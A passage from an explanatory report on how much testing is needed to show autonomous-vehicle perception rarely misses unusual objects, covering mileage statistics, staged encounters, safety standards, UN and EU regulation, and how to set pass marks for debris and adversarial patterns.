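After a million kilometres without a miss, the true miss rate could still be three per million kilometres. To show that the rate is below one per 100 million kilometres, a team would need to drive 300 million kilometres without a miss. A hundred cars that each drive 100,000 kilometres a year would take 30 years to cover that distance. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 474 million kilometres.

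Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if someone notices every miss and the software and the roads stay the same. An update can change how the car responds to a particular object, so kilometres driven before the update are weaker evidence of the new version's safety. Willers and colleagues add that the world changes too, for example when manufacturers release vehicles that look different.

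For a rare object, the number of encounters matters more than the distance driven. If a car meets a chain across an entrance once in a million kilometres, a million kilometres without a collision amounts to one successful encounter, which is compatible with almost any failure rate. Three hundred encounters without a miss would give an upper bound of about 1% per encounter. A team can stage that many in a few weeks, as long as it varies the chains, places and light, because 300 passes by the same chain would be closer to one encounter than to 300.

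A good overall crash record leaves the risk from rare objects uncertain. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite a Waymo figure of one accident per 210,000 kilometres on average. They consider such company reports biased because most of the driving is in common, simple situations. This is a reason to be careful about what the figure covers, but it does not make the average wrong.

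At that rate, a fleet would have about 476 accidents in 100 million kilometres, enough to measure the overall rate to within about 9%. If the fleet met ten chains in that distance and hit every one, the total would rise by 2%, too little to distinguish from chance. If it avoided all ten, the true failure rate for chains could still be as high as 26%. Waymo's recall over gates and chains is therefore compatible with a good overall record, and only a separate count of these collisions would reveal such a problem.

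Mileage is weaker still as evidence about attacks, because a fleet that has never met an adversarial sign has no record against one.

### Standards and law

Regulators and standards bodies treat natural hazards and deliberate attacks mostly in separate documents. ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as when a network labels a pallet as road. It does not cover cybersecurity threats. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, with the aim of leaving as few unknown hazardous scenarios as is reasonable. ISO (2022) includes chapters on evaluating the remaining risk, recommending release and monitoring the system in operation. The 2022 edition is still current, and work on a draft of the second edition began in July 2026, according to ISO.

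ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) applies to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour that results from insufficient AI outputs, among other causes, and describes properties that a developer can use to build a convincing safety argument. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. Both documents leave the developer to choose and justify what counts as acceptable risk.

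Deliberate attacks fall mainly under UN Regulation 155, which has been in force since 2021 and has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024. To get a vehicle approved, a manufacturer must have a cybersecurity management system, identify and assess the risks, test its countermeasures and watch for attacks on vehicles in use. The regulation does not set a maximum success rate for attacks. Its lists of threats mostly cover a vehicle's software, data and communications, so a manufacturer should add stickers, posters and projected patterns to its risk assessment.

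In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. One of them is UN Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, negotiators presenting the drafts in March explained that the rules rely more on safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case than on strict tests with pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

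Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers both accidental and deliberate anomalies. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings, which would include lost cargo. Developers must also take measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no minimum figures, but it requires developers to declare their systems' accuracy and the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

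Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, because the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 2* exempts products under certain older safety laws, including those on vehicle approval, from most of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 109* page, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts new EU rules on approving automated vehicles.

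Other perception systems may come under Article 15 itself, but later than planned, because a regulation amended the Act in July 2026 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

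### Choosing a pass mark

None of these documents sets a numerical pass mark for unfamiliar objects or adversarial patterns, so a developer has to choose one and defend it. For natural anomalies, it can work backwards from the harm it will accept. Suppose the limit is one harmful collision with debris per 100 million kilometres, a car meets dangerous debris in its path every 50,000 kilometres, and one miss in ten causes a harmful collision. Over 100 million kilometres, the fleet will meet 2,000 such objects, and missing all of them would cause 200 harmful collisions. To stay within the limit, the cars can miss at most one object in 200, or 0.5%.

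By the same 3/n rule, 600 independent staged encounters without a miss would support that claim. With one miss, the team would need about 950. The assumptions also need evidence. If cars met debris twice as often as expected, for example, the permitted miss rate would halve. Debris calls to the highway patrol and the fleet's own recordings can help check these assumptions.

No such calculation is possible for attacks, because nobody knows how often someone will try one. A team can instead set a pass mark for a specified attacker. For example, it might require that specialists given the detector's weights, a colour printer and four weeks can keep a pedestrian hidden until the car reaches its stopping distance in no more than one of 100 approaches. The requirement should also state the maximum patch size, the number of patches and the lighting. When someone publishes a stronger attack, the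 team has to repeat the test, even if the software has not changed.
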